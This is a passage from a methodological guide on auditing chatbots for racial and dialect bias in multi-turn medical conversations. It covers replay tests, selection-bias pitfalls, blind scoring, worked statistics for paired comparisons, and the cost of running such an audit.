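Scripts are still useful for finding which reply made the outcome worse. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) examined 237 conversations in which models had done worse than when they got the whole task at once. The researchers replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's recorded messages. At least one replacement improved the final result in 63.7% of the conversations, although most replacements changed nothing. As the paper notes, this method doesn't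 capture how the user's next messages would have changed. If an auditor replaced the model's question about stress with one about family, User A's recorded answer would still be about stress.

For the adaptive users, the auditor can use the design from *TurnFlow*, in which one model interprets the latest reply, fixed rules decide how the user responds, and a model writes the message. The auditor can replace the model-written messages with answers the human writers prepared in advance, to keep the simulator from acting out a stereotype.

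### Do not adjust for facts the model brought out

An auditor who finds that User A gets milder advice may want to check whether the two men gave the model the same information. Comparing only conversations in which both mentioned their fathers would hide part of the bias the auditor is looking for, because the model's questions determined who mentioned his father.

In the earlier example of the missed question, it would remove the whole 10-point gap, because the model asked one group the question less often but then applied the same referral rule to everyone.

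The adjustment can reverse the result. Suppose half the versions of the case are severe and half are mild. The model asks User B about his father every time. It asks User A in every severe version but in only 20% of the mild ones. After asking, it refers User B in 95% of severe versions and 55% of mild ones, and User A in 90% and 50%. In the mild versions where it doesn't ask User A, it refers him 20% of the time.

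| Conversations compared | User B referred | User A referred |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75% | 58% |
| Only those in which the model asked about family | 75% | 83% |

The model treats User A worse at both steps, but he seems to do better in the second row because that row leaves out most of his mild cases. Comparing severe cases with severe cases and mild with mild would correctly show him doing worse, but by only 5 points instead of 17.

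*A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in police records, which include only the people whom officers stopped. Even if officers discriminate both in whom they stop and in when they use force, a comparison among the people they stopped can suggest discrimination in the opposite direction. The researchers estimate that ignoring this selection in New York's stop-and-frisk data could understate the effect of race on the risk of police force by a factor of ten or more.

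The auditor can safely adjust for anything settled before the first message, such as the version of the case or the writer. The same caution applies to two of the outcomes. A model can yield only if it has given a warning, so comparing yielding among the men it warned leaves out those it never warned. A better measure is the share of all conversations that end with the warning intact. To study yielding itself, the auditor can copy a history that contains a warning and add the same objection in each dialect. Likewise, the average turn of the first referral excludes men who never got one, so the table of outcomes counts how many had been referred by each turn.

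### Run the conversations

The auditor should test the product with the same instructions, memory, safety filters and default settings that its users get. Small differences in setup can matter more than the patient's demographic group. When Young and Matthews turned on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning, it offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often on the Q-Pain cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that their results come from bare models, without the safeguards a hospital's system might add.

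Each conversation should start from the same saved account, and nothing stored in one run should carry over to the next. Companies can update a model without changing its name, so the auditor should run User A's, User B's and the control conversations in random order and record the time of each.

The auditor also needs to log the exact text the model received. In a pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, one decision about controlled drugs changed in three of four cases when the patient was a Black woman on Medicaid, and in three of four when the patient spoke limited English. The researchers then noticed that the comparison patient's prompt had contained extra wording at that step, so neither result was clear evidence of bias.

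To measure noise, the auditor runs identical-cue pairs. Half are two runs of User A and half are two runs of User B, because the model may be less consistent with one user than with the other. Setting the same random seed for both members of a pair won't reliably reduce the noise. In Young and Matthews' data, it gave no benefit for 11 of the 22 model configurations that accepted a seed. The two conversations would also soon diverge despite sharing a seed.

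Some runs will fail. In Young and Matthews' study, 70 of the 58,080 answers were unusable. All 70 came from models with reasoning on, often because the model ran out of space before answering. Young and Matthews checked that the failures were not concentrated in one group. An auditor should do the same and report failed runs rather than quietly replace them.

Before relying on the results, the auditor tests the procedure by planting a disparity. Identical-cue pairs are best for this because they contain no real group difference. In a separate set of these pairs, a colleague labels one member of each pair "group 1" and secretly tells the model not to ask about family history in a fifth of group 1's conversations. If the model normally asks 80% of the time and always obeys, its asking rate in group 1 falls to 64%, so the audit should find a gap of about 16 percentage points. If the scorers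 miss this gap, they would probably miss a real one too.

### Score the transcripts without knowing the group

Scorers who know which man is Black may read the same reply differently, and removing names from the transcripts isn't enough to prevent this, because dialect can also reveal a user's race. Scorers can judge most outcomes from the model's replies alone. Where they need to know what the user said, the auditor can replace his words with a neutral note such as "reports father's death at 58". Scorers should also guess each user's group. If they are usually right, the material they were given still reveals it.

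A language model can do most of the scoring if its task is narrow. In *TurnFlow*, a model picks out evidence from the final reply, and fixed rules turn that evidence into a verdict. When three different models did the first step, the resulting verdicts matched each other 92% to 96% of the time and matched human judgments 88% to 90% of the time. Errors at that rate can shrink the measured gap between groups. If a scorer misclassifies 10% of replies in each group, it will measure a true gap of 12 points as 9.6.

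Asking the same model to score a transcript ten times barely helps, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In one set of tests in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. Having people check a random sample from each group is better.

### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose the auditor runs all 200 versions once with User A and once with User B. The model's final reply refers User B to emergency care in 140 conversations and User A in 116. In 44 pairs only User B gets the referral, and in 20 pairs only User A does. The auditor also runs 200 identical-cue pairs, and the two final replies differ on the referral in 56 of them.

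| Comparison | Only first user referred | Only second user referred | Flip rate | Directional difference | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User B and User A | 44 | 20 | 32% | 12 points | 0.004 |
| Identical cues | 29 | 27 | 28% | 1 point | 0.89 |

The flip rates differ by 4 points, which is less than one standard error. This is unsurprising, because a uniform gap of 12 points would add only 0.12², or 1.4 points, to the flip rate. But the direction is clear from the split of 44 to 20.

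The size of the gap is less certain. With b pairs favoring User B, c favoring User A and N pairs in total, its standard error is:

√(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N = √(64 − 24² / 200) / 200 = 3.9 points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 4 to 20 points.

The auditor still has two explanations to check. First, the auditor compares User B with the reworded User B. If rewording also lowers his referral rate by about 12 points, the finding is about wording in general. The auditor then compares the advice with the clinicians' ranges. If the clinicians considered emergency care necessary in all 200 versions, the model gave dangerously mild advice to User A 84 times and to User B 60 times. If they considered it unnecessary in the mild versions, some of User B's extra referrals were mistakes.

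The transcripts may suggest a cause for the gap. Suppose the model asked User B about his family in 160 conversations and User A in 120. The auditor can repeat the audit with both men mentioning their fathers in the first message, which is safer than adjusting the original results for the difference. If the gap falls from 12 points to 2, the difference in how often the model asked probably caused most of it.

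### Why 1,600 turns are not 1,600 observations

Each man has 200 conversations of eight turns, so the model writes 1,600 replies to each man. An auditor who rates every reply for, say, a dismissive tone gets less information than 1,600 separate observations would give, because a model that is dismissive in the third turn of a conversation is likely to be dismissive in the fourth.

The intraclass correlation measures this. It is the share of all the variation in ratings that comes from differences between conversations rather than between replies within one, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains for texts by the same person. If the correlation is ρ and each conversation has m turns, the effective number of observations is:

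n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 this gives:

1,600 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 1,600 / 4.5 = 356

Suppose the scorer marks 11% of replies to User A as dismissive and 8% of replies to User B. With 1,600 independent replies each, the 3-point gap would be 2.9 standard errors, which is strong evidence. With 356 each, it would be 1.4, which could easily be chance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this use of the formula a rough first approximation, but it is good enough for planning.

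In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) analyzed 202 real chatbot conversations and found 81 associations that seemed significant when every turn was counted separately. After a correction for dependence between turns, 34 of them were no longer significant. The conversations came from only five users, so the proportion may be quite different elsewhere. Schessl also surveyed about 30 papers with turn-level statistics and found that 26 did not correct for this dependence.

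Grouping can make some comparisons more precise. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent answers for comparisons between prompts. Comparisons between models were more precise because every model answered the same prompts and could be compared within each one. The auditor's pairs have the same advantage, since both men in a pair have the same version of the case.

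A simple way to handle both effects is to resample whole pairs. The auditor draws 200 pairs at random, allowing repeats, calculates the gap, and does this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms the 95% interval. If the 200 pairs are rewordings of 20 stories, the auditor should resample the stories, keeping all the pairs from each story together.

### Several outcomes and results that show nothing

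The auditor tests the primary outcome separately at the 5% level. For four secondary outcomes, the auditor can use Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next by three and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. Suppose the p-values are 0.003 for asking about family history, 0.02 for mentioning a cardiologist, 0.03 for a referral by turn 4 and 0.20 for keeping the warning. The first becomes 0.012 and passes. The second becomes 0.06, so it and the remaining two count only as leads for a later audit. Each question or option scored separately adds another test.

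Now suppose a name in memory gives a split of 29 to 27 among 200 pairs. The estimated gap is 1 point with a standard error of 3.7, so the equivalence bound is:

1 + 1.645 × 3.7 = 7.1 points

The audit found no difference, but it could not rule out the loss of seven emergency referrals per 100 users. The auditor should have agreed on an acceptable margin with clinicians beforehand. If the margin is 3 points and there is truly no difference, an 80% chance of showing equivalence takes roughly:

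8.6 × flip rate / margin² = 8.6 × 0.28 / 0.03² = 2,700 pairs

The factor of 8.6 comes from the 90% interval and the 80% chance of success. Finding a large bias takes far fewer conversations than showing that any bias is small.

A bound can also look reassuring because the cases were too easy. In Young and Matthews' second study, 9 of 17 configurations offered the reference patient an opioid at least 95% of the time on the Q-Pain cases, which left little room for a difference. In the worked example, the model refers 70% of one group and 58% of the other, which leaves room for a gap in either direction.

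### What it costs

For dialect, the main pairs require 400 conversations. The identical-cue pairs add 200 if the auditor reuses one main run in each pair, and the reworded User B adds another 200. The total is 800 conversations and 6,400 replies, not counting any planted tests or secondary cues.

The model rereads the whole conversation before each reply, so cost grows faster than the conversation's length. Suppose each turn has 100 tokens from the user and 300 from the model. Over eight turns, the model reads about 12,000 tokens and writes 2,400. At hypothetical prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, a conversation costs about 5 cents, and all 800 cost less than $40. Stored memory, long instructions and reasoning add to the cost. In Young and Matthews' study, DeepSeek wrote an average of 72 tokens per answer with reasoning off and 1,326 with it on.

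Human labor costs much more. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on each of the 200 versions, they work about 33 hours in total. Checking a quarter of the transcripts at six minutes each takes another 20 hours, and the writers must produce hundreds of messages in each dialect. Most of this work can be reused, so testing the next version of the model requires little beyond running the conversations and checking the transcripts.
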